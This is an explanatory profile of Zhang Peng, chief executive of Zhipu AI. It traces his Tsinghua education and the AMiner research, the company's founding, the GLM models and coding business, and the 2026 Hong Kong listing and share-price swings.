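# Zhang Peng: from Tsinghua computer science to chief executive of Zhipu AI

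## What did Zhang Peng study and work on at Tsinghua University?

Zhang Peng (張鵬; Zhang is the family name) is a Chinese computer scientist and a co-founder and the chief executive of Zhipu AI (Zhipu), a Beijing company that develops large language models. These are neural networks with very many parameters, trained on text to predict missing or following words. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026) names Zhang as one of its three executive directors.

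Before Zhipu, Zhang studied and worked almost entirely at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He enrolled as an undergraduate in 1998 and later worked there until the end of 2020. According to Caixin Global (2026), he joined the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) after his master's degree in 2005. KEG is a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department, known for its work on knowledge graphs, databases of entities, such as people and papers, and the relations between them.

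Two Tsinghua academics recur in Zhang's career. Li Juanzi (李涓子) received her doctorate from Tsinghua in January 2000, became a lecturer there in December 2001 and has been a professor since December 2008. Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026) credits her with founding KEG in 2001 and counts Zhang among her students. But the profile gets a character of her name wrong, and she was a postdoctoral researcher for nearly all of 2001, so the founding claim needs better support. Tang Jie (唐杰) finished his doctorate in 2006 and turned down better-paid offers to stay at the university. He then spent thirteen years on AMiner, an academic search system, according to Sina's *1.2万亿！中国团队，挑战美国最强AI，一战封神* (2026), a reposted magazine profile.

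### The degrees, and when the doctorate came

Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December 2025 gives the most detailed formal account of Zhang's education. It lists three degrees, all from Tsinghua: a bachelor's and a master's in computer science and technology, and a doctorate in electronics and information, which he received in June 2025. Other profiles date the doctorate to 2018. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026), for instance, lists a PhD in computer science from that year.

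The most likely explanation is that Chinese alumni identify themselves by the year their class entered university, marked with the character 级, whereas Americans normally give their graduation year. *张鹏：站在时代潮头，拥抱大模型新可能* (Huang, 2023), a profile for Tsinghua's alumni magazine, gives Zhang's class years as 1998, 2002 and 2018. The last is for an engineering doctorate known as the "innovation leader" programme. Together with the dates in the prospectus, these years form a consistent sequence.

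| Degree | Year of entry | Degree received |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's, computer science and technology | 1998 | July 2002 |
| Master's, computer science and technology | 2002 | July 2005 |
| Doctorate, electronics and information | 2018 | June 2025 |

Tech Buzz China lists the same innovation leader programme beside the year 2018. It also dates his bachelor's degree to 1998, the year it says he arrived at Tsinghua. The page seems to have given the entry year instead of the graduation year in both cases.

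Nobody could have earned a degree from this programme in 2018. Its first students, at most 100 of them, started that September, according to Tsinghua University's *清华大学创新领军工程博士项目首期（2018年）招生FAQ* (2018), a set of answers for applicants. Tsinghua University's *清华大学创新领军工程博士培养方案*, the rules for the class that entered in 2020, sets the normal length of study at three to four years and the maximum at eight. If the same limits applied to the 2018 class, Zhang's six years and nine months were well over the normal time but within the maximum. He was therefore still a doctoral student when Zhipu began in June 2019 and when Huang profiled him in 2023. He had held his doctorate for about seven months when the company listed.

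The programme awards a professional doctorate in engineering, although the prospectus uses the abbreviation "Ph.D." Tsinghua designed it for experienced professionals. It wanted industry leaders who had run or held key roles in major national engineering projects, and also founders of technology companies ("techpreneurs" in the FAQ). The entry conditions for the following year, listed in Tsinghua University's *清华大学创新领军工程博士项目二期（2019年）招生简章*, included a master's degree and at least five years of work, or a bachelor's degree and at least ten. Applicants also had to submit their employer's opinion on part-time study. Zhang had worked for thirteen years by then.

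"Electronics and information" also does not mean that Zhang changed fields, because Tsinghua University places its computer science department in that category, together with automation, software and several others. The category is one of eight into which a national committee regrouped China's professional engineering degrees in early 2018. The programme encourages joint supervision by an academic and someone from industry. Neither the prospectus nor Huang's profile names Zhang's supervisors or the subject of his thesis, which would be the best single guide to what he regards as his own technical work.

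Zhang began working at Tsinghua in August 2005, a month after his master's and before his doctorate, and stayed until December 2020. His last eighteen months there overlapped with the start of Zhipu. The prospectus gives these dates but not his post, although the same chapter traces Li's rise from lecturer to professor and lists Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, as a senior engineer at Tsinghua.

### How AMiner works

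AMiner, first called ArnetMiner, was the KEG project from which Zhipu later grew. It went online in 2006, Zhang's first full year on the staff. In an undated set of slides, *AMiner (ArnetMiner)*, Tang complains that academic search had been "treated as document search" and had ignored meaning. For the query "data mining", an ordinary search engine for papers returned papers, while AMiner returns people who work on the subject, each with a career history, research interests and a network of collaborators.

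The method goes back to *ArnetMiner: Extraction and Mining of Academic Social Networks*, a 2008 paper for the data-mining conference KDD by Jie Tang, Jing Zhang, Limin Yao, Juanzi Li, Li Zhang and Zhong Su. The system it describes has to solve several problems in turn, and early errors carry through to later steps.

It starts by building a profile of each researcher from the web. The profile has fields for the researcher's post, employer, address, email and research interests, and for the university, subject and year of each degree. In the sample Tang describes, 70.6% of researchers had at least one homepage or page introducing them. About 60% of the content was ordinary prose and 40% was lists and tables, so a program could not rely on a fixed layout to find the fields.

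Tang's example is the page of Ruud Bolle, a researcher at IBM, whose biography lists a master's degree in electrical engineering from Delft in 1980, a master's in applied mathematics in 1983, and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Brown University in 1984. The software must label "1984" as the year of the doctorate and match each "electrical engineering" to the right degree. It uses a conditional random field, a statistical model in which the right label for one piece of text depends on the labels of the pieces around it. A year on its own is ambiguous, but a year beside "Ph.D." and the name of a university is very probably the year of a doctorate.

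Then the system attaches papers to profiles, which is difficult when researchers share a name. The problem is severe in China, where a single common name may belong to more than 200,000 people, according to Microsoft, which worked with Tsinghua on academic data. Tang shows 26 different researchers called Jing Zhang, and says that three people called Yi Li graduated from his own laboratory. A shared institution is therefore weak evidence that two papers have the same author. Papers from different institutions may also have the same author, because 70% of researchers in his data had moved at least once.

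AMiner treats the papers under one name as points in a network. It links two papers if they share another co-author, if one cites the other, or if they appeared at the same conference. It links them more loosely if their co-authors differ but have written together elsewhere. Each paper has a hidden label, the person who really wrote it. The model, a hidden Markov random field, gives a higher probability to an assignment of labels when linked papers have the same label, and the program searches for the most probable assignment. In Tang's diagram, eleven papers under one name fall into three groups, one for each person. The program also has to estimate how many people share the name.

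An invented example shows the reasoning. It adds institutions and topics to the co-author links and replaces the probabilities with simple points. Suppose a library holds six papers signed "Zhang Peng":

| Paper | Co-authors | Institution | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen Rui, Sun Yue | North University | News search |
| 2 | Chen Rui | North University | Knowledge graphs |
| 3 | Sun Yue, Ma Lin | River Institute | News search |
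| 4 | Gao Min | Harbour Hospital | Lung imaging |
| 5 | Gao Min, Xu Fei | Harbour Hospital | Tumour detection |
| 6 | None | North University | Bridge vibration |

Each pair of papers gets 3 points for a shared co-author, 1 for the same institution and 1 for the same topic. Each pair assigned to the same person then loses 1.5 points, since otherwise there would be no penalty for putting all six papers under one author.

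Papers 1 and 2 share Chen Rui and a university, which makes 4 points. Papers 1 and 3 share Sun Yue and a topic, which also makes 4. Papers 2 and 3 have nothing in common, but assigning all three to one author still scores 4 + 4 + 0 − 4.5 = 3.5, while pairing paper 1 with only one of the others scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The best reading is that one researcher wrote all three and moved from North University to the River Institute. Papers 4 and 5 share Gao Min and the hospital, and belong to a second Zhang Peng, who works in medicine. Paper 6 shares only a university with papers 1 and 2. Including it in their group would add 2 points and subtract 4.5, so it goes to a third Zhang Peng, who studies bridges.

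That last step could easily be wrong. A paper with a single author has no co-author evidence, so if the first Zhang Peng once wrote about bridges on his own, this method would attribute his paper to someone else.

With the papers sorted, AMiner can work out what each person knows about. The 2008 paper uses a topic model, which treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities and an author as a mixture of topics. The model imagines the writing of a paper as a series of draws: for each word, pick one of the authors, pick a topic from that author's mixture, then pick a word from the topic. Conferences and journals enter the same way, as something that a topic makes more or less likely. The program then works backwards from the real papers to the mixtures that would best account for them. The probability of a word *w* for an author *a* is a sum over topics *z*:

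P(w | a) = Σ P(w | z) × P(z | a)

The first invented Zhang Peng has two papers on news search and one on knowledge graphs, so his topic mixture is roughly 2/3 news and 1/3 knowledge graphs. If the word "journalism" has a probability of 0.03 in the news topic, 0.003 in the knowledge graph topic and 0.0001 in medical imaging, he scores 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021. His medical namesake, whose papers are all on imaging, scores 0.0001. The system would rank him far above his namesake in a search for experts on journalism, even if the word occurs in none of his titles. AMiner ranks experts by combining a score of this sort with ordinary word matching.

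Tang acknowledges that if the program finds the wrong homepage, everything it extracts from that page is wrong too, and that even a correct reading of one page leaves out what is on LinkedIn, Wikipedia or Google Scholar. His group later matched people across such sites. Other work used the dates and co-authors of papers to infer who had supervised whom.

According to Tang's slides, which cite papers up to 2015, AMiner held more than 136 million researcher profiles and 101 million papers, and had been visited from 8.32 million internet addresses. Conference organisers and the publisher Elsevier used it, and China's national science foundation used it to find reviewers for grant proposals. Microsoft later linked AMiner's data, which by then covered 155 million papers, to its own graph of 166 million papers. Its announcement cites a conference paper from February 2018. Checking every possible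 pair of papers would have taken about 26 quadrillion comparisons, so the two teams used hashing, which compares short codes instead of full records, and found nearly 65 million matches. According to Caixin Global, AMiner has had over 30 million users since 2006.

### What Zhang himself did in the laboratory

Little is documented about Zhang's own part in this work. He is not an author of the 2008 paper or of any of the papers that Tang cites for profile extraction, name sorting, matching people across sites or detecting supervisors. The Zhangs listed on these papers are Jing, Li, Yutao and a D. Zhang. Microsoft calls Tang the founder of AMiner, and Sina quotes the same description from Tang's social media page.

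Huang links Zhang most closely to AMiner, placing him in the laboratory where it began. According to Huang, Zhang best remembers the company of fellow students and their shared hope that their research would leave the laboratory and solve practical problems. Commercial use of AMiner came under discussion in 2013. In 2018 government ministries encouraged researchers to turn their results into products, and Huang writes that Zhang and his co-founders hoped they could do more with AMiner. This suggests that Zhang worked on the applied side of the project, but Huang does not say which parts of the system he worked on or what his title in the team was.

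His place on the innovation leader programme also suggests that Tsinghua University saw him in 2018 as an accomplished engineer or a technology entrepreneur. The university required applicants for the 2019 class to have led important engineering projects or played a central part in them, and the programme had sought similar people the year before. The projects that persuaded the university to admit Zhang are not public.

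In the prospectus, Li and Liu both list a first prize from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in October 2013, a Beijing first prize in November 2017 and a national second prize in September 2021. Zhang lists none of them, which is a little puzzling. This doesn't show much, because the prospectus does not connect the prizes with AMiner or any other project, and such awards usually limit how many people can be named. Still, if Zhang had led the laboratory's main research, he would probably have been named on at least one.

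Publications and patents would normally fill the gap, but with a name this common they can mislead badly. The word "Tsinghua" on a paper is not enough to show that it is his, just as "North University" was not enough for paper 6 in the invented example. A paper by a "Peng Zhang" from these years is safely his only if it also gives KEG as the affiliation or has known members of the group as co-authors.

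In November 2009, early in Zhang's time on the staff, the China Association of Press and Technology Professionals gave him the fourth Wang Xuan News Science and Technology Award. The prize is named after the computer scientist who brought laser typesetting to Chinese newspapers, and is given for technology for the news industry. The prospectus gives only the award's name, the body that conferred it and the month, but a news project at KEG is a reasonable guess for the winning work. Tech Buzz China lists news mining, the automatic extraction of information from news reports, among Li's research interests, and that would fit the prize much better than an academic search engine.

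## How was Zhipu AI founded, and how did Zhang come to run it?

Eight shareholders set up Zhipu on 11 June 2019 with a registered capital of RMB10 million. According to Turing Post, the company began at Tsinghua University Science Park in Beijing. Zhang, one of the eight, had the smallest stake, 0.40%, or about RMB40,000 of the capital.

A company note printed with Huang's profile describes Zhipu as an enterprise for commercialising KEG's research. At first this meant knowledge graphs. According to the prospectus, the company's value rose before its Series A funding round because products based on knowledge graphs had begun to bring in steady income and the research team had started training large language models. In 2020 Zhipu won its category in a start-up contest for Tsinghua alumni, which put the founders in touch with officials, investors and other entrepreneurs.

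### What moved from the university, and on what terms

The prospectus lists the first shareholders as follows.

| Shareholder | Stake in June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai, a partnership controlled by Liu Debing | 49.38% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture capital fund | 10.67% |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% |
| Liu Debing, in his own name | 0.80% |
| Dr Xu | 0.80% |
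| Zhang Peng | 0.40% |

Liu was the general partner of Beijing Lianpai, so he decided how it voted. Together with his own shares, this gave him control of 50.18% of the company.

The prospectus's account of the founding does not list the patents, software or data that Zhipu received from Tsinghua, or give a price for them, but the shareholdings suggest one. Liu, Tang, Li, Xu and Zhang held 27.97% in their own names, and Huakong held 11.99%. Together they held 39.96% of the company, and the five individuals had almost exactly 70% of that. Chinese universities often give inventors about 70% of the shares they receive for a technology and keep the rest. It looks very much as if the founders valued Tsinghua's technology at 40% of the new company, or RMB4 million at face value, and Huakong took the university's part. This would also explain why Liu held 0.80% in his own name when he already controlled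 a partnership with nearly half the shares.

Huakong's work on another spin-off supports this reading. A Tsinghua University case study (2026) lists Huakong, alongside the university's research office, as a service body in the creation of Infinigence, a company that speeds up large models on mixed hardware. Tsinghua licensed some patents to Infinigence seven months after the company was registered, and exchanged the technology for shares only in March 2025. Zhipu's arrangement differed because Huakong held shares from the first day. However, the prospectus calls Huakong an independent third party, so its role as the university's representative remains an inference.

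If the inference is right, the shares also show how the inventors divided the credit. Tang had 79% of the inventors' total, Li 14% and Zhang 1.4%. Zhang's small share would fit his absence from the laboratory's main early papers and prizes, although seniority and bargaining probably affected the split too.

A later transfer of rights is better documented. In a funding round completed in January 2022, Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan Technology acquired 5% of Zhipu in exchange for intellectual property that valuers put at about RMB20.37 million. Zhiyuan is also the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which ran the Wudao project that Zhipu joined after 2020, so the rights may have come from that project.

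People moved more gradually, and Zhang kept his Tsinghua job for the company's first eighteen months. Other Tsinghua graduates joined him at Zhipu, and Huang writes that some left top companies abroad to do so.

### Who founded the company

Tech Buzz China's company profile, *Zhipu AI / Z.ai (智谱AI)* (2026), names only Tang and Li as founders. Other accounts give longer lists, all of which include Zhang.

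| Account | Founders named |
|---|---|
| Prospectus | Liu Debing, Li Juanzi, Tang Jie, Dr Xu, Zhang Peng, Wang Shaolan |
| Caixin Global | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng, Liu Debing |
| Tech Buzz China, on the company | Tang Jie, Li Juanzi |
| Tech Buzz China, on Zhang | Zhang Peng, Wang Shaolan "and others" |

The last two rows come from the same publisher but have no names in common, which suggests that "founder" is used loosely here. The company profile lists the two professors whose laboratory supplied the research, while Caixin lists the three men who now lead the business. Both lists could be right, but both are incomplete as a record of the 2019 founding.

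The prospectus is the best guide to that record because a company has to answer for what it tells investors, but its list of founders is partly a matter of choice. The list includes Wang, who held his interest indirectly through Beijing Lianpai. It omits Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua academic, and Meng Zhaojun, an outside investor, who held theirs the same way.

Tang's position is the most confusing. He was the largest individual shareholder in his own name, and the prospectus lists him as a co-founder, but he is not one of the company's nine directors. Caixin calls him chief scientist, but the prospectus gives that title to Zhang Bo. The title may have passed from one man to the other in the six months between the two sources, or Caixin may be describing Tang's work rather than his official title.

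His influence comes partly from an agreement to act in concert, under which shareholders vote together. Tang, Liu, Li, Xu and Zhang are parties to it, as are Beijing Lianpai and two partnerships that hold shares for staff. Chang and Li (2025), writing for the technology news site DIGITIMES Asia, describe Tang and Liu as the company's effective controllers. Both men co-founded the company with Zhang and have much more power over the votes than he does.

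### When Zhang became chief executive

The published dates for Zhang's move into senior management are more than four years apart. Tech Buzz China lists him as chief executive from 2019 to the present. The prospectus gives 11 June 2019 as the date he joined the group, but 1 January 2024 as the date of his appointment to senior management. Turing Post reports that he took over as chief executive some time after the founding, but gives no date.

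The 2019 date is weakly supported because it comes from the same profile that gives the wrong years for Zhang's degrees. It could easily be the year he co-founded the company, copied into the wrong place. If it is correct, he began running the company while still on Tsinghua's staff.

January 2024 is the only exact date backed by a formal document, but it may not be when Zhang started doing the job. The prospectus also dates his appointment as a director to 26 March 2025, the day shareholders converted Zhipu into a joint-stock company, according to a footnote. It gives the same date for Liu, the chairman. Such dates can record a legal step by people who were already in charge.

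Zhang has been at Zhipu since its first day and has held a formal senior management post since January 2024. By the spring of 2023 he was already one of the company's public faces. In April of that year Caixin ran a headline with his view on how big a large model has to be, and Huang's profile from later that year shows him on stage at the launch of a new model. Neither the headline nor the profile gives his job title, and it is unclear whether anyone else ran the company before him.

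### How the leaders divide the work

Caixin describes Tang as responsible for technology, Zhang for commercialisation and Liu for capital. This division may be too simple, and Caixin's English text is an AI-generated digest of a longer article. The prospectus gives Zhang a wider role covering business development, research and development, and daily operations. Liu is responsible for strategic planning, business direction and overall management, and Li advises on research and strategy as a non-executive director.

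The two accounts differ most on research, partly because the prospectus sets out the duties of directors and so has no entry for Tang. Someone on the board has to be responsible for research, and that is Zhang, but Tang could still make most of the scientific decisions.

The financing contracts support Caixin's description of Liu. When Zhipu issued convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) to four investors in 2024 and 2025, Liu and Tang were parties to the agreements alongside the company, but Zhang was not.

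### The turn to large models, and the retreat from the largest

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Huang writes that it was more capable than Zhipu's team had imagined. The team decided to put more money and effort into models, expecting many applications to be built on systems of that size. By the end of the year Zhipu had begun work on its own training method, GLM.

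Zhipu also took part in Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That comparison makes Wudao look more impressive than it should. According to Huang's company note, in 2021 Zhipu trained a trillion-parameter model, probably this one, with a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model consists of many smaller networks and sends each word to only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given word. GPT-3, a dense model, uses all of its parameters for every word.

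Even with this saving, Wudao was expensive and slow to train, which Caixin says is why Zhipu turned to smaller GLM models. Huang presents the decision as a matter of principle, saying that while others pursued higher parameter counts, Zhipu worked on better algorithms so that customers with little computing power could use its models. Both explanations could be true, but Huang was writing for an alumni magazine that promotes Tsinghua start-ups, so cost seems more likely to have been the initial reason.

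The first result, in September 2021, was GLM-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters. Zhipu was valued at RMB852 million after its Series A round and RMB1.9 billion just before the next round, an increase the prospectus attributes to this model.

### How GLM learns

Huang's profile quotes a complaint that GPT, BERT and T5, the main designs for language models, all came from Western scientists, and that China had no framework of its own. Zhipu developed GLM in response. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues described the method, which trains a model by having it fill in blanks, in *GLM* (2021).

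Take the sentence "The laboratory became a company in the summer of 2019." The training program removes one or more stretches of text and puts a single marker in place of each:

The laboratory ____ in the ____ of 2019.

The model has to restore "became a company" and "summer". It writes each missing stretch one word at a time, from left to right. While doing so it can see all the remaining text on both sides of the gap, along with the words it has already filled in. The probability it gives to the first answer is a product:

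P(became a company | rest) = P(became | rest) × P(a | rest, became) × P(company | rest, became a)

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Training adjusts the parameters to raise this probability across an enormous amount of text. The program also shuffles the order of the gaps, so the model sometimes restores "summer" first and can use it as a clue for the other gap, and sometimes fills the other gap without that clue.

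A GPT model only continues a text, so it would have to predict "became" from "The laboratory", without using the date that follows. BERT, a Google model from 2018, uses the text on both sides but predicts each hidden word separately, so neighbouring predictions may not fit together. BERT also gets one marker per hidden word, which reveals the length of the gap. GLM gets one marker for the whole gap and has to predict when to stop.

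Filling short gaps trains the model to understand a passage. If the gap runs from the middle of a text to its end, the task becomes the same as GPT's, and the model learns to write. So Huang can describe GLM as doing both continuation and gap-filling. He adds that in theory it trains more efficiently than GPT.

### The return to size: GLM-130B

In late 2021 Zhipu went back to models with more than 100 billion parameters. According to Caixin, the team wanted better generalisation, meaning the ability to handle tasks unlike those in the training data. To save money, the company bought used graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, from game developers.

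Huang describes several rounds of fierce argument before the team settled on 130 billion parameters. They wanted a dense model of GPT-3's class for its accuracy, but it also had to run on a single server. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes. A server with eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors has 320 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the calculations. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 350 gigabytes and would not fit.

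The team hoped that anyone could download the model for free and run it on cheap equipment, so they also got it working at a reasonable speed on a server with eight older V100 processors. These have 256 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the model needs in the two-byte format, so the engineers must have compressed the model or kept part of it outside that memory.

Training took two months. Machines failed at random, connections between them became congested, and the program used more memory than expected. The model's gradients, the values used to adjust its parameters, sometimes grew out of control. In August 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B, which works in Chinese and English.

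The release made Zhipu well known, but the company still trailed OpenAI. In a set of slides titled *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Tang (2023) lists the model as a milestone but concedes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a generational gap in his team's research.

### What Zhang contributed to the two turns

Zhang later publicly endorsed the return to larger models. In April 2023, Caixin reported in a headline his view that a large model needs at least 50 to 60 billion parameters, far more than GLM-10B had. It is not known which side he took in the arguments of 2021. Huang attributes the decisions to "the team" throughout, and quotes Zhang only on how hard the search had been compared with how simple it looked afterwards.

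Tech Buzz China credits Zhang with leading GLM's development. It is doubtful that he led the scientific work, because he is not one of the seven people who wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the method. The paper's first author, Du, appears to have moved to the company, because the prospectus lists a Dr Du Zhengxiao, an algorithm expert, among its core research staff.

*GLM-130B* (Aohan Zeng, Xiao Liu, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the larger model, does list a Peng Zhang near the end of its authors, shortly before Tang. The name is common, but with Tang and Du as co-authors this is very probably Zhipu's Zhang. Computer science papers usually list the people who did most of the technical work first and those who supervised or provided resources last. Zhang's position fits an executive who organised the people, money and machines for GLM-130B better than it fits one of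 the model's designers.

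## What has Zhang done and said as chief executive since ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after GLM-130B. Over the next two years Zhipu built rivals to many of OpenAI's products and raised money to pay for them. It raised more than RMB2.5 billion in the first ten months of 2023, according to *智谱AI*, a running list of news about the company on the Chinese technology site DoNews. In June 2024 it cut the price of GLM-4-Flash to RMB0.06 per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A month later it opened a video generator to the public. At a company event that June, Zhang called 2024 the first year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities. He has since become more careful with the term.

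Zhipu's consumer products did poorly. Its chatbot app had 10.43 million monthly users in March 2025, against 97.36 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to 36Kr's *一个扭转命运的决定* (2026), an account of the company's change of course that relies heavily on unnamed employees and shareholders. Zhang has acknowledged this weakness, comparing Zhipu to a male science student at Tsinghua who is clever and very capable but doesn't offer much "emotional value". He also said that Yang Zhilin, the founder of the rival company Moonshot, understood ordinary people's needs better. In 2024 a hardware maker built one of Zhipu's supposedly most empathetic models into a product. When an employee testing it typed that he was feeling a bit down, it told him to turn on the air conditioner.

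### The turn to coding

The larger threat was to Zhipu's main business, installing customised models for companies and government bodies. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. One employee told 36Kr that, conservatively, nearly 30% of Zhipu's customers switched to DeepSeek. Zhipu offered some of the others very deep discounts to stay.

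In May 2025 Zhipu's top executives and a few shareholders held an emergency strategy meeting. The company had been building separate models for text, images, video and code, but they decided to put its money into one large model for reasoning, coding and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Many shareholders objected to the cost of making even larger models. The plan also conflicted with the installation business, because a combined model would cost far more to run on a customer's own machines than a small one made for the job.

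The result was GLM-4.5, released in July 2025. Zhipu trained it on 15 trillion tokens of general data and another 8 trillion of reasoning, coding and agent data. The change of direction had delayed the model from April, which seems inconsistent with a decision made only in May. Zhou (2026) writes in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* that Zhipu began moving resources into coding early in 2025. The meeting probably settled a change that was already under way.

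GLM-4.5 came close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at coding for a seventh of the price, and large customers began asking to connect it to their programmers' tools. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to Chinese-controlled companies. Zhipu let Claude's users switch by changing one web address in their software, and launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, the same month.

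Zhang attributes Zhipu's success in coding to foresight. In *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, a translated 2026 conversation published by Geopolitechs, he tells Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investment site Xueqiu, that Zhipu understood the importance of coding "early and accurately". But employees told 36Kr that reasoning, coding and agent work had roughly equal priority when training began, and that coding became more prominent because customers kept asking for help with software development. The employees' account is more convincing, since people at a successful company have little reason to play down its foresight. The leadership still deserves credit for the costly decision to build one strong model, without which Zhipu would have had no coding product to sell.

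### Selling access to the models

Zhang says Zhipu worked out its business model, "model as a service", around 2020 or 2021. The company runs the model on its own or rented machines, and customers pay to use it over the internet. Zhang compares this to water or electricity, which must be standardised, affordable and easy to get. An outside team first developed the business, and Zhipu later absorbed it.

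Installations on customers' premises still brought in 84.5% of revenue in 2024 and 73.7% in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. They were also more profitable, with a gross margin of 48.8% in 2025 against 18.9% for cloud services. But each installation needed more people, and a model could be out of date by the time it was running. Employees described making presentations for customers and even collecting customers' children from school to get a project signed off.

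Early in 2026 Zhipu made paid access a much higher priority, partly because many shareholders thought the installation business could not support a high share price. By the time of the annual results, the Coding Plan had more than 242,000 paying developers. Zhipu had raised the plan's price by 30% in February and dropped the discount for new customers. Its charges for direct access to the models had risen 83% since the end of 2025, and demand still exceeded the available computing power.

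Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 and made it free for anyone to download. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the model ranked second for front-end web development on the Code Arena leaderboard, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang (2026) in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

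36Kr reports that Zhipu's annualised recurring revenue, the yearly total if current sales continued, reached US$1 billion in July. It had been US$500 million to US$600 million in May. Zhipu did not comment on the July figure.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 on 23 November. GLM-5.4 passes its calculations through the same 28 layers twice, which gives it more computation without more parameters. The company's platform had passed 10 million developers a few days before GLM-5.4's release, according to 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*.

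### The listing and the size of the company

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at an offer price of HK$116.20 a share. Zhang gave each employee a red packet of RMB200. MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, listed a day later. Its shares rose 109% on their first day, and it was soon worth almost twice as much as Zhipu.

Zhipu set out to raise about HK$4.35 billion but reported gross proceeds of HK$5.0 billion in its annual results. The second figure is almost exactly 15% higher, the usual size of the extra block of shares that underwriters may sell when demand is strong, so both figures are probably right.

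The share price has swung enormously since then.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (offer price) | HK$116.20 | about HK$51 billion |
| 22 June (peak that day) | HK$2,980 | over HK$1.3 trillion |
| 8 December (morning) | HK$395.20 | about HK$193 billion |

At its June peak, Zhipu was worth more than twice as much as the smartphone maker Xiaomi, based on Caixin's figures. The value in the last row is the December share price, from 第一财经's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026), multiplied by the 487.6 million shares reported in Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Z.AI Co., Ltd. is Zhipu's new registered English name, which it proposed in June along with a second listing in Shanghai.

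The shares had lost 87% of their peak value in under six months, though anyone who bought at the offer price had still more than tripled their money. Figures from 36Kr suggest why the peak could not last. 36Kr calculated that Zhipu would need annualised revenue of about US$6.2 billion to justify a value of HK$1 trillion at the price-to-sales ratio of Anthropic, which Zhang has chosen as his benchmark. Zhipu had US$1 billion. At the same ratio, the December value would need only about US$1.2 billion.

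Zhipu's revenue has grown quickly from a small base. According to the prospectus, it was RMB57.4 million in 2022 and RMB124.5 million in 2023. It reached RMB312.4 million in 2024 and RMB724.3 million in 2025. Zhipu lost RMB4.72 billion in 2025, about RMB6.50 for every RMB1 of sales. It spent RMB3.18 billion on research and development that year, and had 1,094 permanent employees at the end of it.

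The company has used its share price to raise far more than it did at the listing. In July it sought HK$31.4 billion from a sale of new shares (Cao 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). Zhipu also has RMB20.14 billion of interest-free bonds due in 2027, which investors can exchange for shares at HK$892.50 each. The exchange was attractive in June, but at the December price investors would get shares worth less than half of what Zhipu owes them. Unless the price more than doubles, most will want their money back. The bonds total nearly 28 times the company's 2025 revenue.

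Zhang has been an executive director since March 2025. He has little voting power of his own at Zhipu, and votes with Liu Debing, Li Juanzi and the other parties to their acting-in-concert agreement. In April 2025 he received the title of national Model Worker, which the Chinese state awards every five years.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company anything covered by US export rules, including Nvidia's advanced processors. Zhipu said that the decision had no basis in fact, and that the listing would have no substantial effect because the company had mastered the core technology for every stage of building a large model.

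The models that followed partly support the second claim. In a speech in Changsha on 9 November 2026, Zhang said that Zhipu now trains and runs its models entirely on very large clusters of Chinese-made chips. 王, 何 and colleagues (2026) report in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* that he described the work as a close collaboration with Chinese chipmakers on computing, storage and the connections between machines. In its annual results, Zhipu claims that its models run about as efficiently on these chips as on the best foreign ones, but it also reports a shortage of computing power since February 2026. Chinese chips have evidently let Zhipu keep working, but this doesn't show whether it would have grown faster with free access to Nvidia's.

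Zhang also said in Changsha that Zhipu had chosen a "fully independent and controllable" technical route from the start, with its own algorithms and code that its engineers wrote line by line. That may be fair for the software, but it does not hold for the hardware, since the team designed GLM-130B to fit on a server of Nvidia A100s.

### What Zhang expects of AI

In the Xueqiu interview, Zhang says AGI has no authoritative definition, and that people can very probably achieve it if they define it sensibly, though how long it will take remains uncertain. He says AGI has been Zhipu's goal since its first day, and that the company has its own definition.

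Like Alan Turing, Zhang favours judging a machine's intelligence by what it does. He describes one view in which AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across various abilities. Engineers can then work out which abilities are missing and how to add them. This makes the goal practical, but Zhang does not list the abilities that count, so it would be hard to tell when his company had reached it.

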